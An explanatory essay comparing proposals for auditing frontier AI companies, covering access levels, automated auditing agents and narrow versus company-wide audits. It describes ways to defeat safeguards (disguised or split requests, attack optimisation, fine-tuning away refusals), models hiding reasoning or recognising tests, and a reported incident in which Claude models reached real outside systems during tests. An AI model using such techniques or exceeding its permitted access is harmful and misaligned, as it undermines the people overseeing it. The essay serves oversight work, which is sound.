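# Proposals for auditing frontier AI developers, and what an automated auditor could do in them

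## What it means to audit a frontier AI developer

In an audit of a frontier AI developer, a party independent of the company checks the company's safety and security claims and practices against stated criteria, using information that the public cannot see. A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds AI systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal with more than 40 co-authors, counts systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best on broad tests of ability.

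Accountants have long examined financial statements, and laboratories have long tested batteries and toys, but auditing is very new in AI. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not exist as of December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, and the same paper counts that review among the first audits at the lowest level. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the science and about the evaluators' independence. In September 2026, Krywko wrote in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

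### The parts of an audit

Suppose a company releases a chat model and publishes a claim that a filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. The company also says publicly that it followed its own rule not to release the model until the filter had blocked 99% of test requests.

An auditor of those claims must have no stake in the result. The auditor also needs a standard to check against, which here is the two claims and the release rule, and elsewhere may be a law or accepted industry practice. The evidence must go beyond what the company chose to publish, so the auditor asks for the logs of the filter test, the record of the release decision and the settings of the filter that customers actually get. The audit must end in a conclusion that a customer, an insurer or a regulator can act on without seeing those logs.

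If an auditor only verifies claims, a company can pass by claiming almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that says only that it thought about safety before launch. They therefore want auditors both to verify what a company says and to judge its systems and practices against standards the company did not write.

*Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, ranks assessors' independence by who decides which systems they examine, which questions they may ask and whether the findings are published. Investigators whose scope and wording nobody can constrain are the most independent. A credible outside firm that verifies a company's practices and has little stake in the result is in the middle of the scale. Most audits proposed for AI developers would probably be there too, because the company grants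 access by contract.

The conclusion is the part of an audit that outsiders most easily misread. The public takes a clean financial audit as a guarantee against fraud, although the auditor promised much less. Financial auditors call this long-standing problem the expectations gap. To narrow it in AI, Brundage and colleagues propose giving every audit one of four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which indicate how much confidence its conclusion deserves.

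### How an audit differs from related checks

People in the field use "audit", "evaluation", "red teaming", "impact assessment" and "assurance" almost interchangeably, which is Bogen's main complaint. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses one umbrella term, third-party assessment, for any case in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify an AI system. The terms do differ in meaning, though, as the cyberattack filter illustrates.

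An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Here an evaluator would send the filter a thousand requests and count how many get through. An outsider with an ordinary customer account could do this, and the result would be useful, but it would not show whether the company ran its own test as described, or ran it at all before the launch. An audit may well include an evaluation as part of its evidence.

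Red teaming is adversarial testing: people try to defeat the filter, for example by disguising a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Bogen points out that the term covers two different exercises. A company looking for harms that nobody foresaw needs a broad mix of testers who are free to try anything, while a company testing one particular safeguard may do better with specialists and a fixed protocol. Testing the filter is the second kind of exercise, so it calls for specialists. If they defeat the filter, the company learns of a weakness, but the result is not evidence either way about whether the company followed its release rule.

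An impact assessment describes whom a system could affect and how. For the filter, an assessment might list hospitals that are attacked if it fails and security professionals whose legitimate work it blocks. A company can write the assessment itself before launch, and no one else has to check it. An auditor might later check whether the company wrote one and acted on it.

Certification is an outcome, usually a mark showing buyers that a product met a fixed standard. Brundage and colleagues note that the safety mark of the testing organization UL goes on 22 billion products a year. Certification need not involve an outsider. Under the European Union's CE marking, many manufacturers test their own products and declare compliance themselves, accepting legal responsibility if they are wrong, and only high-risk products need an accredited external body. Certifying the cyberattack filter would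 require an agreed standard for such filters. An audit can use the company's own rule as the criterion instead, and the audit report can include a mixed finding, for instance that the filter works well but managers waived the release rule.

Internal review is the practice most similar to an external audit. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has neglected how developers should organize assurance internally. Employees know where the logs are and would probably be the first to notice that somebody had skipped the filter test, but they answer to the company that wants to launch. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to meet a launch date. Outsiders cannot tell a sound internal review from one that gave in to such pressure.

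A review called an audit may therefore not be one under the definition used here. Before releasing its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic carried out what it called an alignment audit, a search for traits such as flattery or hidden goals. Because Anthropic was examining its own model, this was an internal review, however thorough.

### Why publishing more does not replace an audit

A company could publish the logs that outsiders cannot otherwise see. More disclosure would help, and Brundage and colleagues ask for it. They treat transparency as the base on which an audit builds, partly because detailed public claims give the auditor something to check. But they give several reasons why transparency alone is not enough.

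Some information is dangerous to publish. A full account of how a developer's cyberattack filter works would help attackers evade it, and developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse their models to make chemical or biological weapons. Other information is a legitimate trade secret. Companies also choose what they publish, and readers can rarely work out from it the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or dropped a bad result. A developer may run its most capable model only internally, or supply a version with fewer safeguards to chosen customers, and testing the public product won't uncover the risks of either.

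The volume of documents is also a problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that having a million documents helps an auditor no more than having none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. If that is true for a professional under contract, it is even more true for a member of the public who downloads a very large set of documents.

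For now, outsiders mostly have to take AI companies' word about safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes AI safety claims as resting entirely on evaluations that companies produce or assessors that companies select. That is slightly overstated, because government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But as of the end of 2025, developers took part in third-party testing voluntarily.

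### Four kinds of access

How much an auditor can establish depends on what the company opens up, and the field has settled on a few terms for this.

- **Black-box access** means that the auditor can send inputs to a model and see its outputs, and nothing more.
- **Gray-box access** adds a view of some of the model's inner workings or intermediate results, such as its chain of thought, the reasoning text that it produces before an answer.
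- **White-box access** lets the auditor inspect and modify the model fully, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documents, logs and staff.

An auditor needs only black-box access to count how many requests get past the cyberattack filter, but needs outside-the-box access to learn whether the company followed its release rule.

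### Two kinds of automated auditor

An automated auditor is an AI system that carries out audit work with little or no human direction at each step. The term covers two very different kinds of system.

An auditing agent tests another model, called the target model, by questioning it, running experiments on it or inspecting it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three such agents. The first investigates a target freely, using conversation, searches of training data and tools for examining the model's internals. The second writes and runs tests for a behavior that a researcher has named. The third holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. In one demonstration, the first agent found signs inside a target model that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with further checks.

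The other kind of automated auditor reads a company's confidential records and releases only the kind of answer both sides agreed on beforehand. *Auditor in a box*, described in *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, is a working but basic prototype. The company and the auditor first sign a plan that fixes which data goes in, what the AI model does with it and what may come out. The model then runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware also supplies an attestation, a signed proof of which program is running, so neither side can secretly swap in a different one. The output can be as small as one yes or no a week, for instance on whether the developer is training on its model's chain of thought. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a similar design, in which an AI auditor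 in secure hardware answers yes-or-no questions about private data.

Testing safeguards and reading company records provide different evidence, so neither can replace the other. An auditing agent could try to break the cyberattack filter indefinitely without finding evidence of whether managers followed the release rule. An auditor that reads records could find the test log and the launch decision, but would have only the company's own figures on how well the filter works.

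People want automated auditors partly for speed. A developer changes its models and the software around them constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Anthropic, itself a developer, gives a similar reason. It has more models to examine and more to check in each, but its researchers have limited time. Its agents also make it possible to repeat a test under the same conditions. An experimenter can start many copies of an agent from the same point and measure whether a given tool helps them, whereas a person who has already found the flaw planted in a practice model cannot look for it again without knowing the answer.

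Brundage and colleagues guess, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a short audit of a single system would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that continuous auditing of a whole company would cost several million dollars a year. They expect automation to lower the price, but add that rising stakes may justify spending the savings on more computing power for the audit.

Qualified auditors are hard to find, even with ample funding. Auditing a developer takes both technical and governance knowledge. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the few people who have both often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Chiodo went further, telling Krywko that an audit team must match every role on the development team, because an auditor cannot check a job that nobody on the audit team understands.

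A particular advantage of automated auditors that read a developer's records is confidentiality. A human expert who reads a rival's training methods keeps that knowledge after the audit. If the program in the secure hardware can release only a single bit, each run can reveal at most that bit through its agreed output. Brundage and colleagues likewise list AI-written summaries and analyses as a way to use information too sensitive to hand over directly.

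### From single algorithms to whole companies

Earlier audits of algorithms were narrower. An auditor might take one automated system, such as one used in hiring or lending, and measure whether its outcomes differed between groups of people. Bogen notes that the results could later support a challenge under civil rights law. This format suits general-purpose models poorly, because there is no single decision to test and the developer runs many versions of the model at once. Researchers then proposed broader audits. Brundage and colleagues build on this work, including a scheme modeled on financial auditing and layered designs that examine a company's governance, its model and the applications built on the model.

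The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) now pushes harder than any other organization for audits of whole companies. It is a US nonprofit that launched on January 15, 2026, together with the *Frontier AI Auditing* paper. Its co-founder Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, where he worked on policy and on preparing for human-like AI, before leaving in October 2024. He told Kahn that the companies "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing. He set out AVERI's case for examining the organizations that build AI models, instead of the models one at a time, in the podcast *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

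AVERI calls itself a think tank and does not intend to become an auditing firm. It plans to develop standards, build tools, run a few pilot audits, and persuade insurers, investors, large customers and governments to ask for audits, so it is an advocate for the practice it studies. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor supplies a majority of the money. One donor is the AI Underwriting Company, a specialized insurer that has an obvious use for audits and employs two of the paper's co-authors. Other donors include some current and former employees of frontier developers. The paper has a long list of authors, but according to a note on its first page, being an author does not imply endorsing every claim in it.

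## Whether to examine the model, the product or the company

Published proposals differ on what an auditor should examine, and AVERI prefers auditing whole companies. Bogen's *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* plots audits along two dimensions, scope and independence. The proposals differ more on scope than on independence.

At the company with the cyberattack filter, an auditor could test the underlying model to see what attack code it can write, test the chat product with the filter switched on, or examine how the company came to launch the product. A serious fault in one of these might not show up in the others.

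### Splitting the audit into layers

Methods for auditing algorithms were developed for systems with one job, such as analyzing medical images or detecting corporate fraud. A large language model can do many different tasks, and its developer often doesn't know what customers will build with it. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023) therefore proposes auditing at three layers: the company that develops the model, the model itself, and the applications that other people build on it.

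In a governance audit, the auditor reviews the developer's organizational structure and quality management, assembles a dated record of the model's development, and maps who is responsible for what. A model audit comes after initial training, before anyone has adapted the model to a particular use. It covers at least the model's performance, its reaction to unexpected or hostile inputs, how easily someone could extract its training data, and its truthfulness. An auditor could measure truthfulness with the 817 questions of the TruthfulQA benchmark, for example, though a good score would not guarantee truthful answers in a specialized field. In an application audit, the auditor checks that a product's purpose is legal and fits the uses the model's developer intended, then studies how the product's outputs affect people, before launch and continuously afterwards.

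Each audit supplies evidence for the others. If a model audit finds that a model often gets drug doses wrong, the auditor of a medical chatbot built on that model should check whether the chatbot's maker allowed for the weakness. Records of the chatbot's mistakes go back to the model's developer, and the governance auditor checks whether the developer acts on them.

Mökander and colleagues argue that auditing applications is not enough, even if that is where harm happens, because some problems are easier to fix upstream. For example, commercial systems that classified people's gender from photographs made more errors with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The providers improved the systems quickly after researchers published the results, which suggests that the cause was poor risk management rather than a limit of the technology. But what counts as unjust discrimination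 depends on the setting and the country, so an auditor can say little about it from the model alone.

The audit criteria and the access auditors need differ by layer. Application auditors check products against laws, industry standards and ethical principles, and black-box access is often enough. Model auditors need to be able to change the model's parameters and see its training data. Governance auditors need the most access, including to documents, facilities and staff. Mökander and colleagues call this white-box auditing, although much of it is outside-the-box access. At the two upper layers, they want auditors to look broadly for risks as well as check compliance, because in 2023 there were few standards to comply with.

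The proposal requires independent auditors but leaves open who they should be. They could be private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, nonprofits or international organizations, and different layers may suit different auditors. Automation has a small role. Software can analyze training data, or monitor a product's outputs and raise an alarm when they go outside set limits.

Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behavior, divided the work differently in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, published later in 2023. The paper traces the causes of an AI system's effects on the world, from the institutions that make decisions, through training, to what the finished system can reach and use. Apollo calls these last opportunities, such as internet access, the system's affordances.

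The result is five categories of audit. For the company with the filter, they would work roughly like this:

- An AI system evaluation would establish whether the model can write working attack code, and whether it tends to.
- A training design audit would examine the plan for making the model, including the training data and the amount of computing power.
- A deployment audit would assess who should get access to the model, and whether it should have tools such as a web browser.
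- A security audit would test whether someone could steal the model or trick it into misbehaving.
- A governance audit would examine whether the institutions involved are set up to make responsible decisions. Apollo includes regulators and the auditors themselves here, so this category extends beyond any one company.

The training design audit is the most distinctive addition. It can happen before there is a model to test, when a dangerous project is still easy to stop. The criteria are looser than in a compliance check. Auditors ask whether a step is safe and whether it complies with any applicable regulation. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* adds that the amount of auditing should be proportional to a system's capabilities and affordances.

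Apollo wants this done by several outside auditors whose work overlaps, so that one can catch what another misses. It suggests cybersecurity firms or even intelligence agencies for security audits. Apollo itself set out to audit AI systems, so it has an obvious interest in recommending outside auditors. Its description of the five categories does not specify how much access each requires, but the tasks imply a lot, since nobody can assess a training plan with only a customer's access. The description also does not mention automated tools.

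### Holding a company to its own promises

Both schemes leave the auditor to decide much of what counts as acceptable. A simpler approach is to audit the company against what it has already promised. By May 2025, twelve developers had published a safety framework, a document that explains how the company will keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. But outsiders, and many people inside these companies, could not tell whether the companies were following their frameworks.

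In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent party check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, which would assess whether the framework is good enough. They avoid the word "audit" because the company sets the standard itself and audits usually give a higher level of assurance.

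Much of the work is making promises checkable. Suppose a company promises that its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough for a stated use, will remain accurate after launch. Before the review, the company or a hired firm turns the promise into controls, which require two named employees to monitor the safety case and the team to review possible threats every quarter and meet after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls and records whether each is in place. Some promises can't be checked this way. For example, Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, which would hold whether or not the company sought any input.

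Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. They rate the Big Four accounting firms highly on everything except knowledge of AI. Evaluation organizations such as METR know frontier AI well but, at the time of the comparison, had never carried out a compliance review. For all but the cheapest reviews, Homewood and colleagues suggest combining these strengths by using an accounting firm that hires AI specialists.

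The evidence comes in four tiers. Structural information, such as organization charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural information includes internal reports and system documentation. Operational information comes from interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings and following a process from start to finish. Technical information includes logs, test results and the models. A comprehensive review would use all four tiers. In a minimal review, an accounting firm reads only structural information, the company announces that a review took place, and no launch has to wait for the result. Homewood and colleagues think this may suit a first review, but it would tell outsiders very little. They do not discuss automated reviewing.

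A more basic limitation is that a company with a weak framework can easily pass a compliance review. These frameworks mostly concern catastrophes, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Brundage and colleagues compared leading developers' policies with four broad kinds of risk and found that the policies fully covered only information security. The policies only partly covered misuse, unintended behavior and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Even a perfect compliance review would not examine the risks that a policy leaves out.

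The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sees a more modest role for outside assessors. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for them. In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own tests. They may rerun the tests, examine whether a hacking exercise measures hacking or only puzzle-solving, or trace the reasoning from the results to the decision to launch. In robustness work, they apply their own methods or attack the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide the developer with expertise or extra staff, which is closer to consulting than to auditing.

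The report covers assessments of models and their safeguards, and explicitly excludes wider auditing practices and regulatory compliance. Assessors work mainly from the developer's own safety claims and thresholds, and the developer decides when to bring them in and how deeply to involve them. They get only the information they need. The report describes skilled people doing the work and does not mention automated tools.

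Much of the technical advice is sensible. For instance, the Frontier Model Forum recommends rerunning tests whose results are surprising or just below a danger threshold, where a small error matters most. But a developer that chooses the question, timing and depth of an assessment can keep the assessor away from its worst problem without refusing any request.

### An auditor inside the company

An internal audit function avoids some of these limits on access. It is a team within the company that reports to the board, separate from the people who build and launch products. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues described how a frontier developer could set one up.

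They divide the work into three levels. Model-level audits check dangerous capabilities and safeguards such as filters. System-level audits check what surrounds the models, including access controls, activity logs, protection of the weights and incident response. Governance-level audits check whether the right people make decisions with the right information. The system level differs from the application layer of Mökander and colleagues, which concerns products often made by other companies.

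The auditors assess the company against its safety objectives and commitments, using the internal audit profession's standards. They follow a board-approved plan that focuses on the largest risks. They may in principle see everything, but Gomez and colleagues accept practical limits on the most sensitive material, using the same four tiers of information as Homewood and colleagues. Gomez and colleagues favor a chief auditor on staff who brings in outside specialists when needed, so that employees can handle the secrets while the specialists add expertise and some credibility.

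They also give automation more attention than the other frameworks described so far. In what they call continuous auditing, software constantly collects evidence and assesses controls, so nobody has to keep asking engineers for logs. They think it suits system-level controls best. But it needs expensive infrastructure, and somebody has to audit the auditing software, then perhaps any tool used to audit it, and so on.

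Like any internal review, this one cannot reassure outsiders by itself. The design is still useful because an outside auditor with a few weeks would save much of that time if an internal team had already kept good records.

### The argument for the whole company

Brundage and colleagues observe that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. They call this an abstraction error, in which the auditor or a reader of the report treats one part as sufficient to judge the whole. They describe four ways this can happen and cite real incidents for only one, but the company with the cyberattack filter can illustrate the others.

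Developers run many models at once, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved ones. An audit might correctly find that the filter on the public chat product blocks 99% of test requests. But the company might also have supplied a government customer with a version that has no filter, and its own researchers might use a stronger model that can run code on internal computers. The audit's finding would not cover either of those systems. Brundage and colleagues call this problem portfolio blindness.

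The same model can also become riskier without further training, through what they call configuration drift. For example, a week after the audit, an engineer might relax the filter's threshold because customers complain that it refuses harmless questions. Another team might connect the model to a tool that runs programs. The model's weights haven't changed, but the audit no longer describes the product customers use. The same problem arises if the auditor tested a trial version with settings that customers never had.

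A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. If the filter judges each conversation separately, a user can ask in one conversation for a program that finds the computers on a network, ask in another for a program that tries passwords, and then combine the two. The filter passes both requests because each looks like routine work for a network administrator. Testing only the model would miss this danger. It can also make a company look worse than it is, because a model that readily writes attack code may pose little risk behind strong controls.

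Finally, a company may protect its product well but its trade secrets badly. For example, the public service may have secure logins, limits on use and monitoring for abuse, while the model's weights are on a poorly protected server. A thief who copies them can run the model with no filter. This is the error that real events give reason to worry about. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen, and they suspect there are other cases that have not been made public. These thefts show that companies do fail to protect their secrets, but they are not examples of audits misleading anyone, since there were hardly any audits.

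To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to examine three aspects of a company and combine the results. The first is its models and systems, including unreleased models, cheaper variants and special versions for particular customers. The second is its computing hardware, including how much the company has, how secure it is and what it is used for. If the company can account for only 80% of its computing time, the gap may come from bad bookkeeping or an undisclosed training run, and an auditor would want to know about either. The third is governance, meaning how the company makes decisions, handles incidents and treats people who raise concerns. Governance also helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence, since a test report deserves less weight if its author needed a good result to meet a launch date.

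The auditors would be independent private organizations under public oversight, with specialist subcontractors. They would check the company against regulations, industry best practices, and its own claims and policies. The access they need would depend on which of the four proposed assurance levels applies. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to automate procedures wherever feasible, especially for monitoring things that change quickly, such as product settings, as long as people can inspect the automated methods too.

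They tested one part of the scheme, its four kinds of risk, against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI and those that did little harm. This supports their list of risks but has no bearing on whether the company is the right thing to audit.

### The case for narrower audits

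Narrow audits should be cheaper, easier to repeat and easier to standardize than an examination of a whole company, but the evidence on these advantages is more mixed than one might expect.

The price estimates of Brundage and colleagues indicate that a narrow audit costs less in total than a broad one. High prices could also discourage companies from taking part. Some costs of a review are the same however narrow it is, and Homewood and colleagues say these could make reviews too expensive for smaller developers. If only the careful companies pay for audits, they also bear a cost that their less careful rivals avoid.

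The choice of narrow audit matters a great deal, though. Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits as the most expensive of their three levels, the most disruptive to launches and the quickest to go out of date. They rate governance-level audits as the cheapest and longest-lasting, and a combination of all three levels as the most expensive option overall. These ratings are judgments about internal audits, not measured prices, but the reasoning is plausible. A new trick for evading safeguards can invalidate a model test's results overnight, whereas companies seldom change who has authority to stop a launch. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual model audit would miss about two releases out of three.

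As of December 2025, most third-party work was on models, and little of it examined how companies manage risk. An auditor with a small budget might get findings that stay valid for longer from the records of launch decisions than from testing a model.

That auditor should also check what the company does in practice, because sound governance on paper can coexist with bad practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented its risks and written policies for handling incidents. But it had left known security holes unpatched, and attackers got in. Gomez and colleagues use the case to argue that governance audits need technical evidence alongside them.

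Repeatability is a stronger argument for narrow tests. An auditor can send the same thousand requests to the cyberattack filter every day and compare the results. The Frontier Model Forum warns, however, that models give varying answers to the same input and that small changes in wording or settings can shift the results. Interviews are much harder to repeat. Employees may hold back for fear of retaliation, and someone who has already answered a question may prepare a better answer for the next auditor. Yes-or-no checks of dated records, like those Homewood and colleagues describe, come closer to a repeatable test of an organization.

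The company-wide approach itself depends on narrow, repeatable tests, because the only practical way to notice that an engineer has relaxed the filter is to keep running the same small check.

Methods for auditing companies are currently more standardized than methods for testing models. The Frontier Model Forum says that technical standards for testing frontier capabilities are lacking, which makes assessors' results hard to compare. Mökander and colleagues thought in 2023 that existing methods of governance auditing would carry over to AI developers, but that technical audits would need significant changes. System-level auditors can also borrow from established security standards.

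*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) observed that AI auditing for compliance and assurance had no agreed practices or standards. It tried to standardize this work with the "criterion audit", an external audit modeled partly on financial auditing. A criterion audit is meant to assure people that an organization can govern its algorithms, so here too the organization is a large part of what the auditor judges.

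The company-wide proposal is weakest where it moves from many findings to one conclusion. Suppose an auditor finds a good filter, a mediocre security team and excellent records of launch decisions. No standard method exists for turning these into a verdict on the company, and two competent auditors could reasonably disagree. Brundage and colleagues recognize this gap and call for research on what they call an organizational safety and security case, which would combine the evidence in a structured way. Until someone develops one, a narrow finding will often be easier to defend than a broad one.

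Even an audit of the whole company is too narrow for some purposes. Brundage and colleagues deliberately cover only developers, leaving out businesses that only build on their models. They accept that high-risk uses need their own assessments, so the application audits that Mökander and colleagues describe are still needed. A hospital, for example, could connect a well-audited model to the wrong patient records.

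The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. Brundage and colleagues do not object to an audit of a single filter or server, but they want its report to place the finding in the context of the company, and they want all the audits together to cover the whole company. They reject conclusions about the company that rest on a test of one model. They are probably right about this, because a test of one system gives no information about a system that the auditor never saw.

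A sensible audit could begin with an inventory of the company's models, their settings and where they run. The auditor would check the inventory against computing records, then spend most of the budget on narrow tests of the riskiest items. The report on the cyberattack filter could then state which of the company's systems use the filter and which have none.

### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | What the auditor examines | Who audits | Criteria | Access | Automated tools |
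|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mökander and colleagues | Developer, model and applications, in three layers | Independent third parties of any kind | Laws, standards and ethical principles for applications; a broader search for risks above that | Most for governance audits, least for application audits | Monitoring of outputs; analysis of training data |
| Apollo Research | AI systems, training design, deployment, security and governance | Several outside auditors with different specialties | Safety and any applicable regulation | No fixed levels; the tasks imply deep access | None in its account of the five categories |
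| Homewood and colleagues | Whether the company follows its safety framework | Accounting firm, ideally with AI specialists | The company's own framework | From organization charts up to technical systems, depending on ambition | Not discussed |
| Frontier Model Forum | Models, safeguards and the developer's tests of them | Outside assessors, when the developer chooses | Mainly the developer's safety claims and thresholds | The minimum necessary | Not discussed |
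| Gomez and colleagues | Models, surrounding systems and governance | Internal team reporting to the board, with outside specialists | Company objectives and commitments | Unrestricted in principle, with safeguards for secrets | Continuous auditing of controls |
| Brundage and colleagues | The whole company: systems, hardware and governance | Independent lead auditor with subcontractors | Company claims and policies, regulations and best practices | Deeper at higher assurance levels | Wherever feasible, especially to detect changes |

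## The access an auditor needs and what each kind can show

An auditor with an inventory of a company's systems knows what there is to examine, but how much the auditor can conclude depends on the access the company gives. For example, the claim that a model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon is hard to verify with any kind of access, because a single counterexample would refute it and an auditor cannot rule one out through any number of failed attempts to find one.

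### Outputs alone

With black-box access, the auditor can ask the model for help with the steps that novices find hardest, first openly and then by disguising the requests or splitting them into small pieces. If a specialist confirms that one of the answers would really help a novice, the claim that the model can't provide such help is false, and the auditor doesn't need deeper access to show it.

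A run of refusals is only weak evidence that a model won't give dangerous help. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 requests and the model refuses them all. If the requests are a fair sample of what users send, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would get dangerous help. Over a million requests, that still allows up to about 3,000 dangerous answers. The estimate also doesn't apply to a person who wants a weapon, because they will look for wording that works and reuse it.

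A model can refuse to answer a question even when it knows the answer, so auditors ask for a version without safeguards, with the filters off and preferably without the training that makes the model refuse. They still see only outputs, but they can measure what the model knows separately from how well the safeguards hold. Both measurements matter because someone who steals the model can run it without the filters.

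If the version without safeguards also fails, the claim looks much stronger, provided that the tests were hard enough. Tests that hard are becoming difficult to arrange. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, the connection that programs use to send requests to a model. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, so METR could not use these tests to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

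### Reasoning text and probabilities

If the model without safeguards gives a wrong answer to a question about growing a pathogen, gray-box access can help the auditor find out whether the model could not answer correctly or answered wrongly on purpose.

Developers often hide a model's full reasoning text from customers, or show them only a summary. Auditors ask for the full text because it may contain the right answer followed by a decision not to give it, or a remark that the question looks like a test. Such passages are informative, but their absence proves little, because models can leave out considerations that affected their answer.

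Output probabilities help an auditor assess rare behavior. A model writes its answer in small pieces of text, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A customer sees only the piece that the system picks. If a particular dangerous answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, an auditor who sees only outputs would probably miss it in a thousand tries, while a user who tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it. An auditor with the probabilities can calculate that answer's probability directly. However, the auditor has to supply the wording, and the same dangerous advice can be worded in many ways. Developers are also reluctant to release probabilities because competitors can use them to train a cheaper copy of the model.

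### The model's weights

White-box access lets the auditor change the model as well as question it. The most useful change for testing the weapon claim is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. An auditor might train the model on a few hundred examples of answering requests it would normally refuse. If it then gives competent weapons advice, it already had the knowledge, and only a small amount of earlier training was hiding it.

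An auditor has to fine-tune a model carefully, because if the training examples contain specialist knowledge, the model may simply have learned it from them. One way to check is to train a weaker model on the same examples and see whether it improves as much. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, so an auditor can do part of this work without holding the weights, although the developer may screen out the examples the auditor needs.

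With the weights, an auditor can also search for attacks more efficiently. Instead of guessing at new wordings, the auditor can calculate how each small change to a request would raise or lower the probability of a harmful answer, then improve the request step by step. The auditor can also look inside the model for signs that it represents a fact it didn't state, or suppress the internal activity that goes with refusing. These methods can reveal hidden knowledge, but they are still too immature to rule it out.

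If the model still gives no useful help after all this, that supports the claim about as strongly as tests of a model can. But the auditor would not know which version of the model customers get or whether the company had discarded a worse result.

### Records and people

To answer those questions, the auditor needs outside-the-box access. Training records would show whether the company removed papers on dangerous pathogens from the data. If it did, that would explain the model's failure and make it easier to believe, though a model with web search could still find the papers. Internal test results would show whether the published trial was the only one or the best of five.

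Logs record what models and users did, including things that nobody thought to test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth case, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and that Anthropic noticed only in August, while it was collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

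Questioning the released models would not have revealed these incidents. The episode also shows that an outsider's request can be useful before the outsider has read anything, but that a company acting in good faith can overlook relevant logs, so an auditor may never learn of them either.

Auditors ask for decision records to see who approved a launch, when, and on what evidence. If the company's biologists objected in writing and a manager relaxed the danger threshold a week later, the published claim deserves less trust even if each test result is accurate. Interviews help auditors learn what nobody wrote down. For example, an auditor could ask the biologists which test they wanted to run but didn't. Their answers are weak evidence by themselves, but they help the auditor decide which documents to request.

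Even with all of this, a careful auditor would not confirm a claim that the model "cannot" do something. The evidence might instead support the conclusion that, as of a certain date, specialists who had removed the safeguards and spent six weeks fine-tuning the model had not got it to help novices more than a search engine would, and that the company's records contained no contrary result.

### Casper and colleagues' argument

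Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the best-known case for deeper access. Audits of leading AI systems at the time relied mainly on black-box access. Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so good behavior on the tested ones gives little general understanding of a system.
2. An auditor who sees only the final output can't study the parts separately. If a product refuses a request, the model may have refused or a filter may have caught it.
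3. Test results can mislead. For instance, a model may do well because the test questions were in its training data.
4. Methods that explain a system's decisions from its inputs and outputs alone are often unreliable.
5. Finding a failure from outside gives the developer little help in repairing it.
6. White-box access allows stronger attacks, inspection of the model's internals and fine-tuning. Outside-the-box access lets auditors aim their tests better and trace a problem to its source.

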